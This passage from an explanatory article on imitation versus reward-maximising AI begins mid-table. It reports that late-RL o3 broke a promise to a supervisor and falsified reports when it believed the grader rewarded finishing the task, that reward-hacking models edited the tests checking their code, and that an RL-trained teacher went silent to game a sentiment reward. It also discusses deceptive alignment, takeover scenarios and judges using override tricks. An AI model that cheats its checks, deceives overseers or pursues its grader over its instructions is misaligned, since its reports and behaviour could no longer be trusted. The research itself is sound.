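| GPT-4o | – | 21% | – |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | – | 23% | 17% |

ELIZA's low scores show that the judges weren't simply guessing. The persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate without changing its weights, so a test of this kind measures a model together with its instructions. The pass rate also depended on the judges. With the persona prompt, Llama passed as the person in 65% of games with online workers and 45% with students, who could ask one another about campus life.

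Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, whereas they would have picked a perfect imitator about half the time. Reversing every verdict would have identified the machine 73% of the time, so its conversation must have differed from people's in some detectable way. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human. They add that some people would fit that idea better than others, and that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had played the same character.

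Judges mostly made small talk, but they were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions. This may be because more skilful judges were more likely to try these approaches. Judges who chose a witness because it didn't know something also tended to be right.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) found a similar result in Finnish, a language in which the researchers had expected the model to struggle. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The model met the passing criterion the researchers had set in advance, but 36 games are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

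Whether an imitation is detected can depend on how capable the judge is. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) had AI models imitate one another, with AI models as judges. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude spotted the imitation 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more. Ministral, a much weaker judge, was almost always fooled, however many turns it had. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test using spoken conversations, nine AI models did significantly worse than human judges, and several of them classed most conversations as human.

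Passing for a particular person is also harder than passing for a human. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one researcher's messages and asked 20 friends and colleagues to tell it from the real person. They succeeded in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, they compared the system with a friend imitating the researcher, and chose the system seven times. Neither result differs significantly from chance. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a much larger project in which models built from people's answers to more than 500 questions predicted their other answers poorly, with a correlation of 0.20.

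### Poor imitators are distant too

All four tests measure a distance from people, and reward training is only one possible cause of that distance. In the example with three answers, a poor imitator that gives each answer a third of the time has a KL divergence from people, KL(π‖p), of 0.24 nats, while the policy trained for reward with a penalty of β = 1 has a divergence of 0.07 nats. With enough data, a test based on this distance would correctly show that the reward-trained policy is more human-like.

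A tester who knows the reward can check whether a system differs from people in the direction that earns more of it. Chess investigators do this when they count how often a player's moves match an engine's. But this check can mislead. The poor imitator earns 0.33 because it gives the rewarded answer, C, a third of the time, while the policy trained for that reward earns 0.23.

Turing test results are also ambiguous evidence of whether a system was trained to resemble people or to maximise a reward. Judges took ELIZA for a person about as often as GPT-4o, although ELIZA follows hand-written rules and had no reward training. With the right prompt, GPT-4.5 and Llama passed, although both are chat models that had been through post-training. To find out whether a system is pursuing a reward, an investigator has to change the reward and see whether the behaviour changes too.

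## Telling the two apart by changing the reward

Every policy is the best possible one for some reward, so nobody can establish that a system is a reward-maximiser just by watching it. The proof takes two lines. Suppose a policy chooses action d(s) in situation s, and define

r(s, a) = 1 if a = d(s), otherwise 0

The policy earns 1 at every step and no policy can earn more, so it is optimal for this reward.

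If the objective includes a KL penalty, a policy that varies its answers can even be the only optimum. By the earlier formula, a reward of β · ln[π(y)/p(y)] makes π the best policy for a system penalised for moving away from p. When π is the human distribution p, this reward is zero for every answer, so a perfect imitator behaves exactly like a penalised maximiser with that reward.

One behaviour also fits many rewards. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and if all outcomes earn the same reward, every policy is optimal. Calling a system a reward-maximiser is informative only if the speaker names the reward, such as winning at Go, or predicts what the system will do when the reward changes.

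### Moving the goal

Suppose a system starts in the centre of a five-by-five grid, and a marker sits in the middle of one edge, two steps away. Reaching the marker earns a point. An investigator first puts the marker on the right edge, then moves it to the left edge, and finally leaves it there but awards the point for reaching the top edge instead.

| System | Marker and point on the right | Marker and point on the left | Marker on the left, point at the top |
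|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of people who only ever played with the marker on the right | Right | Right | Right |
| RL agent that learned to go right | Right | Right | Right |
| Clone of people who played with the marker on every side | Right | Left | Left |
| RL agent that learned to reach the marker | Right | Left | Left |
| Agent that pursues the point and knows the new rule | Right | Left | Up |

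Moving the marker separates systems that learned a route from systems that learned to find the marker, but each group contains both a clone and an RL agent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known real counterpart to the RL agent that goes right. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run right rather than to look for the coin.

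A clone of goal-seeking people is harder to detect. Suppose people take the best first step 91% of the time and each of the other three steps 3% of the time. A clone that samples moves in those proportions has less than a 1% chance of completing 50 trials without a wrong first step, so its mistakes would probably reveal it. But a clone that always takes its most likely step would never take a wrong first step here.

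Moving the point away from the marker reveals that this clone is an imitator only because the people in its recordings never faced a change of rules. People who knew about the new rule would go to the top, and a clone trained on their games would go there too. Language models have trained on a lot of text about people responding to incentives, so one that imitates people well may respond to a new reward much as a maximiser would.

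### Two measures of goal-directedness

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device if the best description of it is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the best description is a goal that it pursues. Bayes' rule then gives the odds:

odds of agent = prior odds · P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)

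They illustrated the method with an object moving around a grid. A simplified version for the grid above compares an agent that steps towards the marker 91% of the time with a device that steps right 91% of the time. Both take each of the other three steps 3% of the time. While the marker is on the right, the two behave the same way, so more trials don't change the odds. Once the marker moves to the left, a single step left multiplies the odds that the object is an agent rather than a device by 0.91/0.03, or about 30, and a second step left multiplies them by about 30 again.

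The device in this example ignores the marker. A more flexible device could have a table with a favoured step for each of the four marker positions. There are 256 such tables, and if each is equally likely beforehand, one correct step for each position favours the agent explanation by about 176 to 1. Further correct steps bring the ratio closer to 256 but never past it, because one of the 256 tables also sends the system towards the marker every time. The result therefore depends partly on how probable each explanation was at the start. The comparison also shows which description fits a system best, not how the system was trained, so a system trained to imitate goal-seeking people would count as an agent.

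A later measure, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), gives a score instead of odds. It asks how much better an observer could predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n moves, the score is

goal-directedness = max over k of the average of ln[n · q(move)]

where q(move) is proportional to exp(k · value of the move), k is the assumed strength of the pursuit, and the average covers the moves the system actually makes. With the marker appearing equally often on all four sides, a system that always steps towards it scores ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The clone that samples human steps scores 0.98, and a system that always goes right scores zero. If the marker stays on the right, however, the system that always goes right also scores 1.39.

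The measure can be used to search a set of possible goals when nobody knows the correct one. But if that set includes every possible reward, the original problem returns. A system that always moves right gets the maximum score for the goal of moving right, and the score measures only how predictable the system is.

### Shaped by reward or pursuing it

In the grid, an RL agent that reaches the marker may have no representation of points. The researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an agent whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action. The agent may end up with habits or goals that concern rubbish, and nothing in the training procedure guarantees that it will come to care about the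 button.

The main reply is that training can select for pursuing reward even though it doesn't guarantee it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept that a model can earn high reward without representing it. But they argue that working out what the grader (the process that scores outputs) scores highly earns reward in almost any environment, whereas a habit specific to rubbish helps only in tasks that involve rubbish. The toy model in *Physics of RL* supports this. More varied training makes reasoning about reward more likely to win out over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning, and with enough variety the reasoning dominates even if it starts out very rare.

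Training could favour other motives in this way besides wanting reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of such motives and does not treat reward-seeking as especially privileged among them. It also stresses that these motives are far from certain to arise. One possible countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which training prompts explicitly permit the behaviour that the reward encourages, so that a model can earn the reward without disobeying its instructions.

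Turner's argument and the reply are compatible, and neither shows what any particular model does. Retraining the model on a new reward wouldn't show this either, because retraining would change the behaviour of even an agent with no idea of reward. The investigator needs to change what the model believes about the reward while keeping the actual reward the same.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

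Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, built a test on this principle. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, an evaluator in testing or a monitor after release.

Some models already reason openly about graders. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also said that a grader would reward an even one, and a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave an even one. Such reasoning is not a reliable measure, though, because models can act on beliefs they never write down. It can also be hard to interpret, as OpenAI found by the end of o3's capability-focused RL, when elaborate reasoning about grading sometimes made it difficult to tell whether the model thought it was in training or in a test.

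If a prompt states the grader's preference, the model may not believe it, or may recognise a test and choose what it thinks the testers want to see. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and blog posts, all set in a world where the grader has a certain preference. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed AI systems acting on it, because the models might simply have imitated those systems.

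At first they changed beliefs about only one party at a time, and this failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. The final test therefore sets two parties against each other:

1. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers one style and users prefer the opposite.
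2. Another copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses the first style.

If R is the rate at which a copy uses the first style, the result is

gap = logit R(copy 1) − logit R(copy 2)

where logit R = ln[R/(1 − R)]. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks and two ways of building a list. The researchers also ran the test with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law in place of users, and with pairs that left out the grader.

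To check the test, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, its results for the copy trained to please users pointed slightly more to the grader than to users. They blame that copy's training, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, but it also means the test has not been shown to reliably recognise a model that aims to please users.

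### How o3 changed during training

The researchers then tested four versions of o3, saved at different points in a capability-focused RL run without safety training. They fine-tuned each version 36 times, to cover three styles, six pairs of parties and both directions, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gaps in favour of the grader over users, leadership and European law all grew between the early and late versions. The gaps among those three changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

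The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about a broken promise, but smaller and less consistent on two other sets. Højmark and colleagues do not know why. They looked for other explanations of the overall rise, such as later versions absorbing the documents better or having more time to recall them during longer reasoning, but none accounted for it.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool it needs for the job. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse.

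| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

By these figures, the change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished barely changed its behaviour. Most of the difference came from learning that the grader wanted honesty. The early version broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty.

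The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a report to regulators. The effect is therefore less likely to come from the details of one task, although the documents described situations much like the broken-promise task.

A positive gap alone does not show that a model has stopped imitating people. An employee who learned that an automatic checker rejected double quotation marks would probably use single ones, and so would a good imitator of that employee. A gap that grows during RL is better evidence, because the comparison is between versions of the same model. The test also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to achieve something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights.

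### Reward hackers and a failed replication

Redwood Research supplied two more models for the experiment, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5. It had trained them by RLVR on programming tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked their code. If such training makes a model more inclined to satisfy its grader in general, these models should also follow the coding style the grader favours, which is unrelated to the cheating.

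On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose in both models, from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. Redwood had independently noticed more explicit reward-seeking in the gpt-oss model, which fits its larger rise. The documents all described OpenAI's grader, so they may have had less effect on Kimi, which another company developed.

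The evidence that ordinary RL increases reward-seeking comes from a single run of one model family. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after RLVR, but the effect did not appear.

This result is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up was poor. Implanted beliefs also sometimes don't show up during a task, even when the model can repeat them when asked directly. But Olmo may really be different, because its RL may have been too short or too narrow to favour reasoning about the grader, as the toy model in *Physics of RL* would predict. The o3 result shows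 that RL can increase reward-seeking, but we don't yet know whether it usually does.

Fine-tuning on documents might also change a model in ways the researchers did not intend. Højmark and colleagues note that the same concern might apply to steering, which changes the network's internal activity directly. They cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which steering against the model's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. This suggests that the model was using the representation to earn some of its reward, although the steering may also have disrupted something else.

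### Which traits reward training spreads

Arguments about why a trait such as reward-seeking becomes more common during RL have so far been mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can find the cause of an unwanted trait and address it directly. The researchers tested the framework on a range of models and RL set-ups.

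*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tackles the same question with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. If T is the average level of a trait in a model's outputs, one training step changes it by

T(after) − T(before) = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in each output, ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that output's probability, and Cov is their covariance under the old policy. This form holds when each output's s stays fixed during training.

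Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the word "wait" appears in 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, or 50% overall. A training step raises the share of correct answers to 60%, so ω is 1.2 for correct answers and 0.8 for wrong ones. The covariance is 0.5 · 1.2 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.02, and "wait" now appears in 52% of answers. The word itself was not rewarded and spread only because it was more common in correct answers. In simulations, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* kept the rewards the same and changed which answers had the trait. The reward followed the same course each time, but the trait's frequency did not, so a developer who tracks only the reward can miss other traits that are spreading.

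*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea to predict the results of RL before it starts. If a behaviour appears in a share f of outputs, its log-odds L = ln[f/(1 − f)] change at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2c · g · f(1 − f)

where g is the behaviour's advantage in reward, measured in standard deviations, and c is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The Beam developers found that combining a behaviour's frequency after SFT with its advantage in reward predicted its later frequency better than the first number alone. By this equation, the log-odds of a behaviour found in 1% of outputs grow about 25 times more slowly than those of one found in half of them, given the same advantage. A habit of reasoning about the grader could therefore stay rare for much of a training run and then spread quickly, and a test early in the run could easily miss it.

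## Two safety proposals built on human-likeness

Training for reward can lead a model to cheat, or to act on its beliefs about what its grader wants. Some researchers therefore propose training powerful systems only to imitate people. Others would still train for reward but keep the system's behaviour close to an imitator's. Both proposals concern future systems that could do great harm if they pursued the wrong goal, so much of the debate is theoretical, and the experiments so far are small.

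### The case for building only imitators

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would then let humanity die out. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, so better training should make this behaviour less likely. Reward training gives no such assurance, because a capable agent might get the most reward by seizing control of whatever produces it. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict capable long-term planning agents without holding imitators to the same rules.

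The argument applies to systems that learn from records of people, but not to the many models that now learn by supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a reward-trained model.

The argument is also less convincing for imitators with powers that no person has had. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion that Cohen started in 2019, he suggested recording a group of people at a keyboard and running many fast copies of the resulting policy, perhaps enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. People may have failed to take over the world only because they couldn't, and these copies might be able to. The argument for the copies' safety therefore depends mostly on its second half, that few people would let humanity die out. Another participant worried that people, and therefore imitations of them, might not be safe in extreme circumstances.

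### Could an imitator learn to plan too well?

Most objections accept that a perfect imitator would be safe but question whether training would produce one. The AI researcher David Krueger raised a version of this objection in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a good imitator has to learn some approximation of planning. People look only so far ahead and want only so much, but the imitator might learn to plan without those limits, because "achieve X" is often simpler to describe than "achieve X as a person would", and learning algorithms tend to favour simple explanations.

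Cohen replied that the data would rule out the unlimited planner, because for most goals such a planner would try to seize control, and nobody in the recordings does. Suppose the unlimited planner starts out a million times more probable than a human-like planner because it is simpler, but gives each recorded action half the probability. Twenty actions are then enough to cancel its advantage. The learner could still treat people as human planners in most situations and as perfect planners in a few. Cohen and Hutter answer that this is a more complicated explanation of the data than treating them as human throughout.

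Krueger called the reply "a very good argument" but doubted that neural networks learn this way. A network might first learn to plan in general and only later refine this into human planning, and it could be dangerous in between. Cohen and Hutter expect training to make that refinement whenever a small change would fit the data better, which is more reassuring about a finished imitator than about an unfinished one. But ordinary supervised training only scores a network's predictions, so the intermediate stage would matter mainly if the developers stopped training too early and used the network.

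Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan, and might then find that controlling people is the best way to reach its goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. For example, if part of the network simulates someone planning to buy computers, it produces a list of emails to send, but the network uses that list only to predict what the person does next. Maia-2 gives this some support, because it plays weakly at low rating settings even though its network still represents stronger moves.

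Cohen and Hutter give a similar reply to a scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator comes to treat its own output as a story about an AI that takes over the world. They argue that the imitator would then write what a human author would write. Human authors can describe a takeover but don't know how to carry one out, so the story wouldn't contain a plan that worked.

### A hostile explanation of the data

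In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a stranger possibility, in which simulated beings manipulate the predictor that simulates them. A very thorough predictor considers many explanations of its data, including some that involve whole simulated worlds. Intelligent beings in one of those worlds might guess that a predictor is simulating them. They could output the same data that the predictor has received, so that it gives more weight to the explanation that includes them. At a critical moment they would output something else, such as instructions for building an AI that serves their interests.

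The ordinary explanation is complicated too, because it has to specify both the laws of physics and where in the universe the data come from. That makes it harder to dismiss this one as too complicated. Christiano suggested that the beings could do better by concentrating on worlds that are important and easy to exploit, as ours may be.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler explanation has the same advantage. The predictor can assume that the data come from a world picked by the beings' method, whatever it is, and leave out the beings. The beings also have to find the right location within the world, so including them doesn't save the bits needed to specify it. If describing the beings takes 50 extra bits of program, and the predictor halves an explanation's prior probability for each bit, the explanation that includes them starts out about 10¹⁵ times less probable.

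The reply works only if "important and exploitable worlds" can be described briefly without describing anyone who would look for them. Cohen and Hutter find this much more plausible than the alternative, but do not prove it. Christiano claims only that his argument may be correct for the AI systems people will actually build. His argument is also about idealised predictors that consider a vast range of programs, and it's unclear how much it applies to neural networks.

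### Deceptive alignment

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more widely discussed danger called deceptive alignment. A network might develop a part that has its own goal and understands that it is in training. This part would make the network behave well during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its goal after release. The original examples concerned agents trained by RL, but many people apply the idea to imitators too.

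Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt it for imitators. First, training keeps such a part only if it helps to predict people, which doesn't require a belief that its world continues after the current prediction. Second, they accept that an imitator may have a detailed picture of the outside world, but they doubt that any part of it would learn how its own outputs affect that world, since it has never observed such an effect. They raise the same doubts about an earlier argument by Yudkowsky, in which the part of a predictor that decides what to think about seizes resources to make its predictions more accurate.

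Their second reason is that the deceptive part would be useless during training, because another part of the network has to work out what a person would do and the deceptive part only approves the result. Training could replace it with a constant "yes", or put its parameters to better use. Similarly, a network that learns to recognise both pictures and music will gradually lose its ability to recognise music if it then trains only on pictures.

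They admit that this is "not a knockdown argument", and that networks which reuse the same parameters for several purposes complicate the argument. The first reason also looks weaker for language models, because they are trained on a lot of text about how developers train and release AI systems, and could learn from it what they had never observed. The evidence that o3 became more responsive to its grader doesn't settle the matter, because those changes occurred during RL.

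### When the imitator cannot match a person

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano makes a simpler objection that does not depend on hidden goals. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does. By most standard measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

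Minimising KL(π‖p) favours failure over slow success. If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. If it ever stacks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that. The cross-entropy loss also favours failure, because the robot cannot raise the probability of a fast success and can only reduce its loss by failing more often. A discriminator would also identify every slow success as the robot's, but it could not be certain about a failure, because the person sometimes fails too.

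In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen replies that a good enough predictor will learn every human behaviour it is able to learn. He thinks that wanting the robot to stack slowly amounts to wanting a system that simply does the task safely, which would be better if anyone knew how to build it. This reply is fair for text, where a model can produce anything a person can type, but it works less well for robots or for a model too small to follow a person's reasoning. Such a model may copy an expert's style and still get the answer wrong, and the imitation loss does not inherently penalise that more than an unusual but correct answer.

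Christiano concludes that an imitator is not guaranteed to avoid actions its user wouldn't take, and that people don't even want such a guarantee. He thinks it is sensible to return to maximisation, for example by training on a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. But this brings back a reward, and the system may exploit the reward's flaws.

### Whether imitators can compete

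Even a safe imitator would be of limited use if other developers could build stronger systems sooner. A participant in *Just Imitate Humans?* argued that they could, because an imitator has to reproduce people's quirks and mistakes as well as their skills, whereas an RL agent needs to understand people only as far as its task requires. Dangerous agents might therefore arrive before imitators good enough to guard against them.

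Cohen answered that an agent capable of taking over the world would need a good understanding of how people reason strategically, so it might be no easier to build than a pure predictor. Planning also takes time that a predictor doesn't need. He conceded that RL has a large advantage at tasks such as chess. Results since then mostly support the objection. For example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero became far better at mathematics through RL than the base model it started from.

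Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, separates the cost of training a system from the usefulness of the result. He thought imitating human language might be competitive for tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. He also discusses imitative amplification, a way to exceed what a single person can do. A person answers questions with help from the current model, the model trains to imitate the person's improved answers, and the process repeats. This works if people can break hard problems into easier ones, but it may fail if some problems need an insight that no series of small steps can replace. In *When to use quantilization*, the researcher Ryan Carey is more pessimistic about imitating human reasoning, which he expects to make thinking faster rather than better.

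### Quantilizers

The second proposal, the quantilizer, is meant to keep some of the benefits of reward. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, proposed it in 2015. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes it as a compromise between a person and a maximiser. A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by their expected reward, then picks at random from the top fraction q, choosing each action in proportion to how likely a person would be to take it.

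In the 60/30/10 example, only C earns a reward. With q = 0.2, the quantilizer samples from the top fifth, which is half C and half a mix of A and B, so it gives C half the time. With q = 0.1 it always gives C, and with q = 1 it is an ordinary imitator.

Since it divides the human probability of each action in the top group by q, and drops the rest,

π(y) ≤ p(y)/q

With q = 0.01, an action that people take one time in a million can become at most 100 times as common, or one in 10,000. Likewise, a 0.01-quantilizer causes at most 100 times as much of any kind of expected harm as sampling from the human distribution, even if nobody thought to include that harm in the reward. In one of MIRI's examples, a system told to reduce cancer might do so by increasing deaths from some other disease. A quantilizer will rarely take such an action if people would almost never choose it.

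Taylor also proved that no other method earns more expected reward with the same guarantee. If nobody knows which actions are harmful, all the harm could come from the action whose probability has increased most relative to human behaviour. To guarantee at most 100 times the harm, a system must therefore take no action with more than 100 times its human probability. A quantilizer earns the most reward within that limit by raising the probability of the best actions to the limit and dropping the others. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes this theorem as the important part of the work, since staying close to a safe policy is a common idea.

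### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the distribution of human actions that the quantilizer samples from. If a learned imitator would cause a disaster one time in a thousand, when people would cause it one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer based on that imitator may cause it one time in ten. Ordinary human actions may also carry large risks that happen to be balanced by large benefits, and a quantilizer can multiply the risks by up to 1/q without preserving the benefits.

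Long tasks are another problem, because if a system quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of ten billion. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it generalises an approach that treats the harm from each decision as independent, which would not cover harm that comes only from a combination of harmless steps. Quantilizing the whole sequence at once avoids the problem, but the system then has to choose among complete plans.

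One practical approximation is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from an imitator and keeps the highest-scoring one. Each output has n chances to appear, so its probability can rise by a factor of at most n, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. But a limit of 100 requires 100 samples per answer, and finding a one-in-a-million solution would take about a million. In a reply to a reader of a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought, a researcher behind a related proposal for risk-averse AI called training a quantilizer an open problem.

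Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied when the method is the best choice. He splits what the designer wants into the stated reward U and a hidden part I, and assumes that people's actions have an average hidden loss of at most k. If the hidden part can only be a loss, a quantilizer guarantees

true performance ≥ average U − k/q

With k = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the hidden loss is at most 0.1 on average. This guarantee disappears if the hidden part can also be an unlimited gain, because good and bad actions may have cancelled out in the human data, and a quantilizer can select the bad ones. In that case, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

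Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the stated reward was for leaning forward. He trained the quantilizers by cloning only the human attempts with the highest stated reward. RL agents trained on the flawed rewards did badly by the true measure in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee. The experiments therefore support quantilizers over careless maximisation but not clearly over imitation.

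### Why a KL limit is weaker

A quantilizer limits how much more common each action can become, while a KL limit restricts only an average, so a policy can use all of the permitted divergence on one very unusual behaviour. A quantilizer's KL divergence never exceeds ln(1/q), so the two kinds of limit can be compared. Suppose people do something harmful one time in a million, and it earns a high reward.

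| q | Highest chance of the harm with a quantilizer | KL limit, ln(1/q) | Highest chance of the harm under that KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 nats | 20% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 nats | 38% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 55% |

Switching to the harmful behaviour completely adds ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, to the policy's divergence from the imitator. This is added only once, however long the behaviour lasts. The imitator predicts each step from the steps before it, so once something strange has begun, it assigns high probability to more of the same, and continuing adds little divergence. With β = 0.05, the penalty for switching is 0.69 units of reward. If the behaviour gains 0.01 extra reward per step, it offsets that penalty in about 70 steps.

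Like a quantilizer, a KL penalty limits how much more common any output can become, provided the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The formula for the penalised optimum gives a limit of exp(1/β) times the output's original probability. This is about 100 times with β = 0.22, but about 485 million times with β = 0.05. If rewards add up over a long task, the limit grows exponentially with the total.

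### RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do

The calculations so far assume that the system stays close to people, but in practice it stays close to a model of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this difference can defeat the purpose of the limit.

Suppose people never take some action, but their imitator gives it a 1% chance because it was trained on too little data to rule it out. The KL from people to the imitator is only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, which is excellent by the standard of imitation training. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from people, KL(π‖p), because it sometimes takes an action they never take. RL can then make that action much more common if it earns a reward.

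Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator, ξ, which considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. It has watched trusted people act for a while. Let U be a reward function with values between 0 and 1, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. For any score v below the best achievable, there is a policy π that scores more than v and satisfies

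KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h))] / ln 2

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognises something, h is the history so far, and d is a constant for the planning code. In words, when something new but easy to describe happens, a policy can pursue a simple reward almost perfectly while staying fairly close to the imitator.

The proof has three steps:

1. Take any explanation of the human data and add an instruction: "once E has happened, maximise U". The new program is longer by at most Δ bits, the sum in the square brackets.
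2. Each extra bit halves an explanation's starting weight, so the new explanation has at least 2⁻ᐞ times the weight of the old one. Before E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change this ratio.
3. When E happens, the imitator therefore still gives at least 2⁻ᐞ of its probability to maximising U. Switching to that behaviour costs at most Δ · ln 2 nats, which is within the bound.

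If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would assign the maximiser a probability of about one in a million, and switching would add 13.9 nats of KL divergence. More data doesn't help much, because it only makes it harder to find a simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

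The theorem doesn't show that the limits developers use today are too loose. Code for planning, the reward and recognising the event might take hundreds of bits, and 500 bits would put the bound in the hundreds of nats. The theorem also proves only that a dangerous policy exists within the limit, not that training would find it. Its imitator can't be run exactly, either. Cohen and colleagues answer that the imitator represents very careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone trying to build better predictors.

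### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model. They used the base version of Mixtral 8x7B to play both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, then trained the teacher by RL. A separate program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

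The researchers first tried the usual KL penalty per token, but it was hard to tune. Either the teacher found a high-reward strategy and ignored the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the teacher learned nothing. They therefore gave the teacher a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and designed its network so that it could not exceed that budget.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating program scored its silence as neutral, at 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more silent turns. It used most of its nats in the first few turns, because after a few empty replies Mixtral became more likely to produce them too. With 10 nats, the teacher shifted towards the same behaviour, but less successfully.

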